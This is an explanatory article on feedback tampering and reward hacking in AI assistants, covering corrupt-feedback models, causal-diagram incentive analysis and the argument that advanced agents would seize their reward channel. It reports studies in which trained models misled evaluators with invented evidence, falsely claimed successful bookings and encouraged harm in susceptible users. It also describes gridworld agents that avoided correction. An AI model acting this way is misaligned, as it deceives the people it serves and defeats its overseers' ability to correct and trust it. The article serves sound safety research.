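# Specifying an AI assistant's objective when it can influence the feedback that measures its success

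## What does it mean to specify an assistant's objective, and how can feedback fail?

An AI assistant is a system that acts for a user, for example by answering questions, drafting messages, making bookings or writing code. Specifying its objective means deciding what counts as doing this well and building that standard into the system. A designer can write the standard for chess as a rule, but nobody has such a rule for being useful to a particular person, so designers rely on feedback. Feedback here means any information that guides learning, such as ratings, comparisons between two answers, demonstrations, corrections and test scores.

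*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a paper from the AI laboratory DeepMind, describes a hypothetical automated personal assistant whose one objective is to be useful to its user. The assistant could learn from demonstrations, by asking what the user would do in some situation, or from ratings, by asking how satisfied the user is. Either way, its actions can change the user's later answers. For example, if it steers the user towards addictive games, the user's wants become easier to predict and therefore easier to satisfy. The ratings go up, although the user might never have endorsed this at the start.

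Kumar and colleagues use the example to ask how to design an agent that pursues a given objective when the agent can influence every feedback mechanism for describing that objective. A designer who distrusts ratings can add demonstrations or a survey, but the assistant can influence those too. A companion paper, *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), adds that the user could also drift towards giving high ratings in general, or towards preferences that a few simple rules describe.

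### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning methods train a system by trial and error, using a numerical score. The system is called the agent, and everything it interacts with, including the user, is its environment. At each step, the agent takes an action based on the environment's state and receives a score called the reward. The agent's policy gives the probability of each available action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected total reward.

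The usual mathematical description is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a distribution p over starting states, a transition function f that gives the probability of each next state once the agent has acted, a reward function r that assigns a number to each action in each state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent's aim is to maximise the expected value of

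r(S₀, A₀) + γ r(S₁, A₁) + γ² r(S₂, A₂) + …

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. This condition can hold even for dealings with a person, who remembers things, because the modeller decides how much the state includes. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, suggest that for an agent acting in the wider world, the state may be the entire universe as physics conceives it. For the personal assistant, it has to include at least the calendar, the inbox, and the user's mood and beliefs. The assistant's actions can therefore change the user as well as the calendar and inbox.

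In a video game, the reward is the score on the screen, but developers of language-model assistants usually have to learn a reward function. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare the model's answers, and developers train a second model (the reward model) to predict those judgements. They then train the assistant using the predictions as the reward. This spares people from judging every answer, but it pushes the assistant towards whatever the reward model scores highly. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) cites language models that frequently produced text that the learned reward function scored very highly but human raters scored badly.

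The raters have mostly been paid annotators. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a growing interest in training instead on end users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which are free to collect and serve companies' interest in satisfying customers. Training on these ratings brings real systems closer to the DeepMind thought experiment, because a conversation reveals a good deal about the user, whereas a model generally has no information about the annotator who will rate its answer.

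### What the designer wants and what the assistant learns from

In an ordinary MDP, the reward both measures how well the agent performs the task and trains the agent. Kumar and colleagues separate these roles. The true reward, which the assistant never observes, defines success by measuring how well an action serves the intended task. The observed reward is the score the assistant receives.

Suppose a designer knew the true reward and wrote the user's real interests into a program that ran next to the assistant. The program would sit on a machine, and its output would pass through a file or wire. An assistant with enough access could alter any of these, so the implemented copy of the true reward is another feedback channel, open to influence like the others. Only the fact of whether the assistant served the user well cannot be altered this way.

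The assumptions that feedback is secure and accurate normally hide this gap. Feedback is secure if it reaches the assistant exactly as the provider supplied it. It is accurate if what the provider supplied represents what the designer really wants. A satisfaction form that covers only speed is inaccurate, even if nobody interferes with it. If a provider records a complete and honest verdict in a log file that the assistant can overwrite, the feedback is accurate but insecure.

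Kumar and colleagues keep the assumption of accuracy but drop the assumption of security, to study one failure at a time. Another of their examples, an AI that manages an economy, shows that fixing one failure does not fix the other. The AI's reward combines unemployment, inflation, GDP and a measure of inequality. Even a long list of indicators probably omits something important, which the AI is then likely to sacrifice. But with a perfect list, the AI could still influence survey techniques so that reported unemployment falls while actual unemployment does not change.

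Researchers had decent reasons to assume that feedback was secure. No move in a simulated game can affect the reward channel, and a laboratory robot often works far from the machines that calculate its reward. Learning only from data collected beforehand also removes most of a system's opportunity to influence its feedback, though Kumar and colleagues expect deployed systems to alternate between collecting data, learning and acting, which would restore that opportunity. A personal assistant has little of this isolation because it works by talking to the person who grades it.

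Concerns about security predate the DeepMind papers. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau called it unrealistic to suppose that agents exist "outside" their environment, and argued that a reward-maximising agent would use a "delusion box", a device for rewriting its own inputs. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei and colleagues discussed the problem in present-day machine learning, and listed the physical presence of rewards in the environment as one of several sources of trouble. They added that an agent that has found an easy way to get high reward will not be inclined to stop.

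### A model of corrupted feedback

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, put the problem into mathematics by adding a corruption function to the MDP. It takes the true reward in a state and returns the reward that the agent observes there. Kumar and colleagues extended the idea from rewards to feedback of any kind, and the result is the corrupt feedback MDP. One step of it runs like this:

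1. The world is in state Sₜ. The assistant takes an action Aₜ and sends a query Kₜ to the feedback provider.
2. The provider answers with the true feedback, Dₜ₊₁ = δ(Sₜ, Kₜ), where δ is the feedback function.
3. The world moves to its next state, Sₜ₊₁, with the probabilities that f gives for the action.
4. The assistant receives D̃ₜ₊₁ = c(Sₜ₊₁, Kₜ, Dₜ₊₁), where c is the corruption function.

Corruption is the difference between D and D̃. The designer judges the assistant by its total true reward, the sum of r(Sₜ, Aₜ), which the assistant does not observe.

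The problem arises at step 4, because c depends on the next state, which the assistant's action helped produce. Suppose the assistant books a trip with a bad connection, which the user would rate 4 out of 10 if they knew all the options. The assistant also sends a summary that leaves out the direct flight, so the user thinks the trip is the best available and rates it 8. Then D is 4, D̃ is 8, the corruption is 4, and a learning algorithm that treats the 8 as the true rating makes such summaries more likely.

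Kumar and colleagues map the model onto their personal assistant roughly as follows.

| Symbol | Role in the model | In the personal assistant |
|---|---|---|
| S | states | the world, including the user's mental state and sources of information |
| A | actions | moving the cursor, sending text to an application |
| p, f | starting states, transitions | how things stand at first, and how the user and the world respond |
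| r | true reward | the user's immediate satisfaction, by their idealised preferences before any manipulation |
| γ | discount factor | how much later satisfaction counts |
| K | queries | questions to the user, including questions about hypothetical actions |
| δ | feedback function | a satisfaction form, a demonstration, or advice about an action's long-run value |
| D, D̃ | true and observed feedback | the answer as it should be, and the answer as it arrives |
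| c | corruption function | the gap between the user's idealised and reported preferences |

The designer chooses the feedback function but not the corruption function, which is part of the world. In standard reinforcement learning, the designer sets the query equal to the action, so the user always scores what the assistant has just done. The model also allows the assistant to ask about actions it has not taken, and some remedies rely on such queries.

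The entry for r assumes that the user has idealised preferences, that these existed before any manipulation, and that they are definite enough to rank whole courses of events. This description fits badly if the user's tastes are still unformed, or if the user hired the assistant to change their tastes. The mathematics requires only that some fixed r exists, which is a much weaker requirement than knowing whose preferences r should represent.

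Even if we assume a fixed r, the problem has no general solution, as Everitt and colleagues proved in the 2017 paper. Suppose true rewards lie between 0 and 1, and every reward function and every corruption function is possible. Then for any world in which a state's true reward is R, there is a mirror world in which it is 1 − R and the corruption function makes the observed rewards the same as in the first. The agent sees the same scores in both, so it cannot learn from experience which world it is in. Whatever it does over ten steps, its true totals in the two worlds add up to ten, so a policy that earns 8 in one earns 2 in the other.

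The formal result is that, without assumptions about how feedback can go wrong, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy. Regret is the shortfall in true reward against the best policy for the actual world. For example, a household robot that gets maximum readings whenever it stands in the shower might conclude that water has short-circuited its sensor. But it can't rule out that the shower reading is correct and the reading for baking cakes is corrupt. Any remedy therefore needs an assumption about how feedback can go wrong. Everitt and colleagues assume that some states are known to be free of corruption and that only a limited number of the others are corrupt. Uesato and colleagues assume that in a given state corruption shifts the answer to every query by the same amount. How well a remedy works depends on how well its assumption fits a real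 user.

### Gaming and tampering

Reward hacking broadly means getting a high score without the intended result. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) define it as what happens when optimising an imperfect proxy for the true reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. They call a proxy unhackable if raising the expected total proxy reward can never lower the expected total true reward. This condition is so demanding that, over the set of all stochastic policies, an imperfect proxy can meet it only if one of the two reward functions is constant.

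Reward gaming is a form of reward hacking in which the agent exploits a flaw in the reward without tampering with the process that produces it. For example, a boat-racing agent that Amodei and a co-author trained in 2016 learned to score by circling a small lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, and it lost every race. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) compares reward gaming to a teacher teaching to the test. An assistant whose reward counts messages cleared from the inbox can game it by archiving them unanswered, since the count is accurate but the designer chose the wrong thing to count.

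Reward tampering changes the process itself. In their 2021 paper Everitt and colleagues sort it by the part of the process that the agent affects:

- Reward-function tampering alters the program that computes the reward. An assistant with access to the right files edits its scoring script so that every day comes out as a 10.
- Feedback tampering alters what the reward function learns from. The assistant deletes the user's complaints before they reach the reward model's training data. Everitt and colleagues class this as a form of reward-function tampering, since the function ends up different either way.
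- Input tampering leaves the function and its training alone and falsifies the information that it receives. If a program checks the calendar to see whether the assistant has arranged a meeting, a fake entry is enough.

A single corruption function can represent much of this tampering. Kumar and colleagues argue that changing the function that computes feedback is equivalent to changing its output at every step, provided that the assistant observes the same numbers. Representing input tampering requires extending the basic model, which assumes that the provider sees the state and the query uncorrupted.

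Gaming and tampering are easy to tell apart when a script computes the reward, but harder when a person provides it, and the literature uses the terms inconsistently. Everitt and colleagues say that tampering excludes gaming, but later describe input tampering as a kind of gaming because the reward function works as designed and receives misleading input. Williams and colleagues, whose chatbots learned to manipulate simulated users, call this behavior "feedback gaming", but note in their related work section that it can be seen as an expression of "feedback tampering". Kumar and colleagues classify manipulating the user as tampering.

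Whether a flattering lie that earns a thumbs-up is gaming or tampering depends largely on where the reward process ends. If it ends at the rating button, the lie is gaming, because the assistant exploits a flaw in the user's judgment without changing the process. If the process includes the user's beliefs, the lie is tampering, because it changes them. A false report that a booking went through both exploits what the user already believes and changes what the user believes, so distinguishing between those two effects doesn't cleanly separate gaming from tampering. Feedback manipulation is the more useful term here. It means acting on a person so that their feedback improves without a matching gain in usefulness, and it can be gaming or tampering.

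Everitt and colleagues make explicit that what counts as reward tampering depends on which conditions the user relies on, for instance that the agent leaves the source code and the training feedback alone. The agent tampers with its reward function when it influences that function by making one of those conditions fail. An MDP alone therefore doesn't determine what counts as tampering. Someone first has to say which part of the world is the reward function and which conditions matter. The list of conditions is short for a scoring script but much harder to write when the feedback comes from a person. An assistant that mentions a train the user had not heard of changes the user's beliefs, and probably the next rating, even though giving such information is its job.

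Kumar and colleagues also concede that they have no principled way to distinguish an agent that actively tampers with its feedback from one that fails to preserve the conditions under which the feedback mechanism works. In one of their examples, an assistant increases the user's screen magnification. This mostly affects the screen, but it also affects the feedback if part of a satisfaction survey becomes harder to notice. In their simulator, experimenters can measure the amount of corruption by comparing the feedback that the provider wrote with the feedback that the agent read. The amount alone can mislead, because random exploration can corrupt feedback when the agent has nothing to gain from it, and an agent can do its task well while corrupting feedback that has no bearing on the task. They therefore recommend looking at corruption and performance together, against a baseline agent.

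With a real user, there is usually no answer free of the assistant's influence to compare against. This is a good reason to ask about incentives, meaning the behaviour an objective or training algorithm favours, whether or not a given system is capable of it. Writing about machine-learning systems generally, Uesato and colleagues argue that even if today's systems do not tamper with feedback, the same incentives may lead more capable ones to do so.

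## Why does maximising feedback reward influencing the person who gives it?

Suppose an assistant works for a user for ten days, and the user rates it at the end of each day. Each day the assistant either helps or sends a nudge, which is a message that makes the user rate more generously, for example by flattering them or lowering their expectations. A day of helping is worth 6 to the user, and a day spent on a nudge is worth 2. The first nudge adds 5 to every rating from that day on, and later nudges add nothing.

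The true reward is what each day is worth to the user, and the observed reward is the user's rating. If the assistant helps every day, both total 60 over the ten days. If it nudges on the first day and then helps, the user rates the first day 7 (2 + 5) and each of the other nine days 11 (6 + 5), for a total observed reward of 106. The total true reward is only 56 (2 + 9 × 6).

| Plan | Total rating | Total true reward |
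|---|---|---|
| Help every day | 60 | 60 |
| Nudge on day 1, then help | 106 | 56 |
| Help for nine days, nudge on day 10 | 61 | 56 |
| Nudge every day | 70 | 20 |

An assistant that maximises its ratings therefore nudges the user once, as early as possible, and works properly the rest of the time. A designer would have trouble spotting the nudge from the record, which shows nine days of real work and a very satisfied user.

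Making the assistant maximise only today's rating doesn't stop it from nudging here, because a nudge earns 7 today and helping earns 6. In general, a nudge with n days left (counting today) loses 4 points and gains 5n, so it raises the total rating by 46 on the first day and by 1 on the last. Planning further ahead makes weaker kinds of influence worthwhile. If the nudge added only 1 to each rating, an assistant that looked one day ahead would help, since helping would earn 6 and nudging 3. One that planned over the whole job would still nudge when at least five days remained, because the gain would exceed the 4 points lost.

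Uesato and colleagues prove a general version for an agent that looks only at its next score. Suppose that some action is more likely than the best action, by a probability D, to lead to a state where corruption adds L to the feedback. The agent prefers that action if D × L is larger than the true feedback it gives up. In the ratings example, D is 1, L is 5 and the assistant gives up 4. If nudges worked on only three users in four, D × L would be 3.75, so the one-day assistant would help instead. The ten-day assistant would still expect to gain 33.5 from nudging on the first day.

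### Finding incentives with causal diagrams

There is no table of payoffs for a real assistant, so researchers want a way to look for such incentives without knowing the numbers. In their 2021 paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams. Each diagram has a square for each of the agent's decisions, a diamond for each reward the agent tries to maximise, and a circle for everything else that matters. A solid arrow means one thing may affect another. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it makes that decision.

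An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it is able to cause the event and the event increases its observed reward. Influencing something can therefore be an instrumental goal only if that thing lies on a directed path, following the arrows, from one of the agent's decisions to one of its rewards. The ratings example has two such paths:

- assistant's action → work done → rating
- assistant's action → user's mood → rating

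The designer wants the assistant to raise the rating by doing better work, but raising it by improving the user's mood counts just as much towards the total. The weather might also improve the user's mood, but the assistant has no reason to try to change the weather, because its decisions don't affect it. The assistant could rename the folders on its own disk, but it gains nothing by doing so if the names don't affect the rating.

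Researchers can use a diagram to rule out an incentive but not to prove that one exists, because an arrow means only that an effect is possible. If this user's ratings happen not to depend on mood, the nudge is worthless even though the path is still in the diagram. Everitt and colleagues give another exception, a reward function that assigns the maximum reward to every state. If a user gives full marks for everything, the ratings give the assistant no incentive to flatter or help them.

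If something affects reward only through the agent's own later decisions, the agent's only reason to influence it is to make it more informative. Suppose an assistant asks whether the user prefers trains or planes, and the answer matters only because it determines which ticket the assistant books. The assistant has reason to ask clearly but not to slant the answer. Some proposed remedies try to make all of the user's feedback affect reward only through the assistant's later decisions.

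Any such guarantee depends on the arrows the researcher left out, because each missing arrow is an assumption that one thing does not directly affect another. That assumption is fairly easy to defend for a robot arm and a computer in another building, but much harder for a conversation and the opinions of the person having it.

### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues test their ideas on a small gridworld, a simulated floor of square tiles. The agent pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them. Its task is to bring diamonds, but no rocks, to a goal area. At each step, the intended reward is the number of diamonds in the goal area minus the number of rocks there.

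The reward the agent actually receives depends on two parameters, one for rocks and one for diamonds, each either +1 or −1. Each parameter is a tile on the floor, and its sign flips when the agent steps on it. Another tile represents the user, and visiting it sets both parameters to their intended values, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The parameters start out wrong, so the agent is initially rewarded for rocks instead of diamonds. The designer is relying on the agent to visit the user's tile and stay off the parameter tiles.

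An optimal standard agent instead sets both parameters to +1 and then collects rocks as well as diamonds. With one of each in the goal area, it receives a reward of 2 per step, while the intended reward is 0. If it had let the user correct the parameters and brought only the diamond, it would have received 1 per step.

In this world, visiting the user corrects the agent by making rocks count against it. The agent therefore does better by its own measure if it avoids the only person who knows the task. In the diagram, the path runs from the agent's action through the reward parameters to later rewards. Everitt and colleagues point out that the user benefits from the rocks and diamonds but rarely from the parameters, so the designer would like the agent to earn its reward only through the rocks and diamonds. They describe agents with different objectives that leave the parameter tiles alone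 in the same world.

The gridworld is simple enough that nobody needs to ask whether the agent understands what it is doing. The researchers do not assume that tampering requires advanced causal reasoning, and they quote the philosopher Daniel Dennett's remark that competence often comes before comprehension.

### Two worlds with the same ratings

The ratings example stipulates that the extra 5 is corruption, but the assistant is never told this. It sees a 6 after helping, a 7 after a nudge, and an 11 after helping a user it has already nudged. Those ratings are also consistent with a world in which the nudge benefited the user. The 2017 impossibility proof by Everitt and colleagues relies on opposite worlds of this kind.

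The opposite world for the ratings example has all rewards on a scale from 0 to 11, with each true reward R replaced by 11 − R. Helping is now worth 5 and a nudge is worth 9. The corruption function also changes, so that the user still gives a 6, a 7 and an 11 on the same occasions as before. If the assistant nudges on n of the ten days, the true total is 60 − 4n in the original world and 50 + 4n in the opposite one.

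Helping every day is the best policy in the original world, where it gives 60, and nudging every day is the best in the opposite world, where it gives 90. An assistant that always helps therefore has a regret of 0 in the original world and 40 in the opposite one, and these values are swapped for an assistant that always nudges. The most cautious policy is to help on five days and nudge on five. Its regret is 20 in both worlds, which is half the maximum of 40 and the lowest that any policy can guarantee.

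The general proof has the same structure. It takes the world with the widest gap between the best and worst policies and pairs it with its opposite. Whatever the agent does, its regrets in the two worlds add up to that gap, so the larger regret is at least half the gap.

An agent can fail even if it tries to maximise the true reward instead of the observed one. The 2017 paper also considers a Bayesian agent with this aim, which assigns a probability to each possible world. The paper makes the agent's task easier by assuming that only a limited number of states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that high rewards are common. Even then, the agent can suffer nearly the maximum regret.

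A designer can reasonably dismiss the opposite world because everyone knows that flattery inflates ratings, but that knowledge comes from outside the ratings, so somebody has to build it into the assistant. Everitt and colleagues considered a mild assumption, that the observed reward is never far from the true one. They rejected it because all their examples of corruption, including the robot in the shower, violate it.

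### What makes tampering likely

An assistant has to find a way to influence the person who gives it feedback before it can benefit from doing so. Kumar and colleagues list several conditions that affect how easily an agent can tamper with its feedback and how much it gains from tampering.

A more capable agent finds more ways to tamper with its reward and recognises sooner that tampering increases it. How much the agent can do with a single action also matters. A robot that controls individual motors would need a long and unlikely sequence of movements to interfere with its reward computer. An assistant that can send an email or start a program in a single action may need only one action to interfere, and could take it by accident while exploring.

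Another condition is how closely the feedback is tied to the task. If policies that do the job well are quite different from policies that tamper, training on the job may never lead to tampering. A robot can move boxes without dealing with its supervisor, but an assistant that has to talk to its supervisor to do anything has no such separation. Kumar and colleagues expect accidental tampering to be hard to avoid in cases like this. The list also includes physical isolation and learning only from past data, both mentioned above.

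The gain from influencing feedback depends on how large the effect is and how long it lasts. An agent would get far more reward by replacing the rating form with one that always returns full marks than by steering the user's attention for an afternoon. But designers can anticipate and block dramatic changes more easily, so small, lasting influences on the user may be the more realistic worry. The gain also depends on the type of feedback and on how the agent uses it, which is the part a designer can change most directly.

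The problem is harder when the feedback mechanism is complicated, because people can't easily tell whether it is working. Kumar and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a trading firm and finds subtle changes to the program that calculates profit. As a result, the firm believes it owns $1 million in assets that would sell for $10. Regularly selling everything would expose the error but would be expensive, so the firm finds out late.

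People are complicated feedback mechanisms too, and an assistant can make a person easier to satisfy in many ways. It could encourage short-term goals at the expense of long-term ones, since there is more data on short-term satisfaction and on easily collected measures such as engagement. It could persuade the user that the services it automates most easily are the most important, or that sources critical of it are untrustworthy. Each of these would raise its ratings without any message that looks like an attack on the rating system.

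### The argument that advanced agents would take over their reward

So far the assistant's objective has been the rating itself. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that even a very intelligent assistant would not work out that its goal is to serve users well, even if they give high ratings only when it has done so. They say an agent that learns its goal from observations can never separate the reward signal from what the signal represents. It may conclude that its operators were pleased by the sending of the reward, and no observation can refute this.

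Cohen and Hutter explain the argument to general readers in The Conversation article *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*. In their example, a magic box displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. An agent sees the number through a camera and chooses actions to maximise it. Its past rewards have all matched both the number on the box and the number the camera saw. To find out which one determines its reward, the agent can put a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward then matches the number on the paper, so from then on the agent tries to control what the camera sees.

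For a personal assistant, the box represents how well the user's life is going, and the camera represents the rating the assistant receives. The assistant could run the experiment by doing a task badly and describing the result favourably.

The conclusion depends on six assumptions. Cohen defends them in a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, and discusses how each could fail.

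1. The agent is at least as good as a human at forming hypotheses about its environment. Cohen's example is an agent that talks to a depressed patient. It could hardly outperform a human therapist without hypotheses about what causes the depression and what might relieve it.
2. The agent understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on that understanding. Cohen allows that some designs might escape this, including agents that stay close to imitating people. He expects imitation to become much less useful once systems are generally better than humans.
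3. The agent has no large built-in bias against the hypothesis that reward comes from the physical channel. An agent that has only ever seen chessboards probably does have such a bias, because "the world is a chessboard" is a far simpler theory than one involving a computer and its memory cells. Cohen expects economically useful agents to model the real world, where the physical theory takes little extra effort to state.
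4. The experiment is possible and costs little. An agent that cares only about a short period might find it too expensive, since the experiment would take up much of the time that matters to it. An agent that has stopped learning can't run it at all.
5. If nobody can find a theoretical argument that something is impossible, an agent with a wide enough choice of actions can probably do it. Cohen himself has designed an exception, in which the AI and its operator stay sealed in together until the end of each episode.
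6. An advanced agent will probably beat a weaker one at any game that it is possible to win. Here the game is a contest with people over resources and infrastructure.

The first four assumptions give the agent a reason to control its reward, and the last two give it the means. Cohen and Hutter argue that such an agent would be dangerous even after it had gained control, because it could always use more energy to protect the camera from accidents and from people. It would therefore compete with humanity for all the energy available.

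In the essay, Cohen puts the probability of an existential catastrophe at 39% or more by adding up the chances he gives to various ways of avoiding one. These are his own judgements, and a reader who doubts one of the assumptions has little reason to adopt them. The third assumption is probably the most open to dispute for assistants built on language models. The human writing they are trained on gives them plenty of material for modelling rating systems, as Cohen would expect, but also for modelling what it means to serve someone well. Cohen replies that a bias towards the second model would have to be strong enough for the agent to dismiss the first without testing it, and that such dogmatism would make the agent less competent in general.

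### Does a trained system want reward?

In the 2022 post *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued against assuming that a trained agent pursues reward. In his view, the training algorithm uses reward to strengthen whatever computation came before it, and the resulting dispositions need not include seeking reward. Training could give an assistant a concern for finishing tasks, or just a habit of agreeing with people, without making it care about ratings.

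A reader's comment on Cohen's essay defends this view with the example of a monk. The monk can work out that narcotics would feel more rewarding than any meditation, and that taking them would change his goals. He may refuse them for that reason. An agent can therefore hypothesise that an action would produce a lot of reward without wanting to take it.

Cohen concedes that a chess agent could collect reward extremely well while trying only to win at chess. But he argues that an agent repeatedly given unfamiliar video games, with 50 plays of each, can do well only by finding out what produces the score and then doing that, which amounts to deliberately optimising reward. He expects an agent that has learned this strategy to at least consider it elsewhere. He also thinks we can learn little about reinforcement learning from the fact that people mostly don't try to maximise their own dopamine,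 because many human drives are innate.

The video-game argument is strongest for systems that observe their rewards and have to learn from them as they go. An assistant trained on users' ratings may never observe a rating, because the ratings may affect it only through training updates. In a basic policy-gradient method, each update changes the assistant's parameters to make the action it just took more likely, in proportion to the rating.

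Suppose each job lasts one day, each user is new, and the assistant nudges with probability p. If a single parameter controls p in the standard way (through a sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability), the expected change in that parameter is

α × p(1 − p) × (7 − 6)

where α is the learning rate, 7 is the rating for a nudge and 6 is the rating for helping. The result is positive whenever p lies strictly between 0 and 1, so training makes nudges more likely on average. If the algorithm had access to the true reward, the last factor would be 2 − 6, and nudges would become less likely. If jobs lasted ten days, with help on the other nine, and the algorithm credited the first action with all ten ratings, the factor would be 106 − 60. None of this requires the assistant to want a high rating or to know that ratings exist.

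Uesato and colleagues distinguish two kinds of incentive. Update incentives, which concern the direction of each training step, are aligned if the expected update never lowers the expected true feedback in any state. Convergence incentives, which concern the policy the algorithm settles on in the limit, are aligned if that policy is the best one by the true feedback. (They define both in terms of a supervisor's approval, but in a one-day job the true value of the day can replace it.) In the example, the expected true reward is 6 − 4p, and every expected update lowers it. If the policy follows its expected updates, p approaches 1. Both incentives are therefore misaligned. Turner's objection does not affect this conclusion, because neither definition involves the assistant's goals.

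Uesato and colleagues chose these definitions to avoid assuming that a learning algorithm maximises some known function. They found that two versions of one of their algorithms, trained with the same feedback, learned different behaviour. This gives Turner some support, because it means that nobody can predict what a trained system will do from its feedback alone.

The objection does change how an assistant would come to manipulate anyone. The factor p(1 − p) is zero when p is zero, so training can't reinforce a nudge the assistant never tries. Cohen's agent could reason its way to a nudge it had never tried, but a system of the kind Turner describes would first have to try one by chance, and would then repeat it because it worked.

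Uesato and colleagues observed this in simulated agents trained to collect apples in a 3D world, where the distance between two movable blocks encoded the feedback. A standard reinforcement learning agent learned to tamper with the feedback by moving the blocks. It did so in 78% of episodes and earned an average true return of 1.0, compared with 14.8 for an agent trained directly on the true reward. Agents that learned from a simulated supervisor's judgement of each action, with no weight on later scores, tampered in only 18% to 26% of episodes. They mostly gathered apples and did not go out of their way to reach a block, but they picked one up or threw it when their route took them past it.

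These agents acted in the same kind of world they had trained in. The update calculation doesn't show how a system will generalise to unfamiliar situations, and Uesato and colleagues leave that question open. Turner's view doesn't rule out interference in those situations either. The commenter who brought up the monk doubted that the two sides disagree about whether advanced agents would intervene in the process that produces their reward. An agent can have a reason to intervene without wanting reward, because later feedback might change its current goals.

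## Do assistants trained on people's ratings learn to manipulate people?

In the ratings example, training makes nudges more common because a nudge earns a higher rating than a day of help. For the same thing to happen with a real assistant, it has to produce messages that work like nudges during training, and people have to rate those messages above honest help. Researchers have looked for both, but mostly in separate studies. The studies that trained models used simulated users or narrow tasks, while the studies of ordinary users measured ratings without training a model on them.

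### Wrong answers that people found more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) would lead models to mislead human evaluators. Until then, the prediction that it would had rested mainly on theory. Earlier researchers had instead told models to deceive people, fine-tuned them on malicious behaviour, or written rewards that were easy to exploit.

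The study used two tasks with answers the researchers could verify. In one, a model read a long passage, picked one of two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge the model's answer to each question, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts, which gave them a reason to be careful.

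Training raised evaluators' approval of the assistant's output by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the set-up, but barely changed the share that was correct. When the reward model was fitted to the reading task, evaluators accepted 65.1% of wrong answers, up from 41.0% before training. Overall, their verdicts were wrong 58.5% of the time, more than the 50% expected from guessing between each question's two options.

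The trained models invented or selectively cited evidence, and made consistent arguments for false conclusions. Their programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the errors that people usually check for. A detection method that had found deliberately planted misbehaviour almost perfectly did no better than chance on these models.

Evaluators with more time might have caught more of this. The programming result also depends on an automatic substitute for hurried people, which rewarded a program during training if it passed the two simplest tests. Wen and colleagues chose that rule after a pilot in which evaluators wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program.

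### Training on simulated users' ratings

The models that Wen and colleagues trained had no information about the individuals who judged them. Williams and colleagues trained chatbots that could pick up clues about their users, who were played by other language models. The researchers set up four tasks in which they expected harmful replies to get high ratings.

| Task | The user's situation | What earns a good rating | What the chatbot learned |
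|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | wants to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing | encouragement | to encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking | wants a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see | no mention of an error | to claim success, put the user off the trip, or carry on as if nothing had happened |
| Action advice | is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | the user tries it and enjoys it at first | to leave out the drawbacks |
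| Political questions | hints at a political opinion | agreement | to agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. Because of its safety training, it behaved well at the start in almost all cases, with some exceptions in the action-advice task. The same model simulated the users' ratings, except in action advice, where the researchers found its ratings too unrealistic and used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini instead. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the openings for about 128,000 different conversations.

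Training ran in rounds:

1. The current chatbot talks to the simulated users.
2. The researchers collect the conversations with especially good and especially bad ratings.
3. An algorithm called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, or KTO, makes replies like the good ones more likely and replies like the bad ones less likely.
4. The updated chatbot starts the next round.

KTO suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down data because it needs only a label on each conversation, whereas RLHF usually needs a comparison between two answers to the same request. The chatbot's replies vary at random, and the algorithm reinforces whatever scored well, without deliberately searching for manipulative tactics. Harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. It also developed in Google's Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

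The conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, so the chatbots didn't have to plan ahead to gain from manipulation. Williams and colleagues also tried training over as many as ten steps, but training became unstable and harm did not increase significantly. They attribute this to their training method, and expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for longer conversations improve.

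### How a chatbot learns to pick out susceptible users

Many people would not give a chatbot a good rating for encouraging them to steal, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy task with two groups of users. The chatbot saw a description of the user at the start of each conversation. Users in one group rewarded harmful encouragement, and their descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Users in the other group rated harmful encouragement badly, and their descriptions implied that they made their own decisions.

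Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to behave properly with everyone else. In one demonstration, the researchers gave the same trained model two users who differed only in their character traits, and it encouraged harmful behaviour only in the susceptible one. The result also held when the descriptions no longer explicitly called the susceptible users gullible.

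The ratings example shows why such a small minority is enough. Suppose each job lasts one day, 2% of users respond to a nudge, and the rest rate a nudged day at its true value of 2. An assistant that nudges everyone earns an average rating of 2.1, compared with 6 for helping everyone. An assistant that can tell the users apart can nudge only the 2%, help the rest, and average 6.02. Training on ratings therefore rewards targeted manipulation even where it strongly discourages manipulating everyone. The average rises by only 0.02, so nobody would notice the change by watching overall satisfaction.

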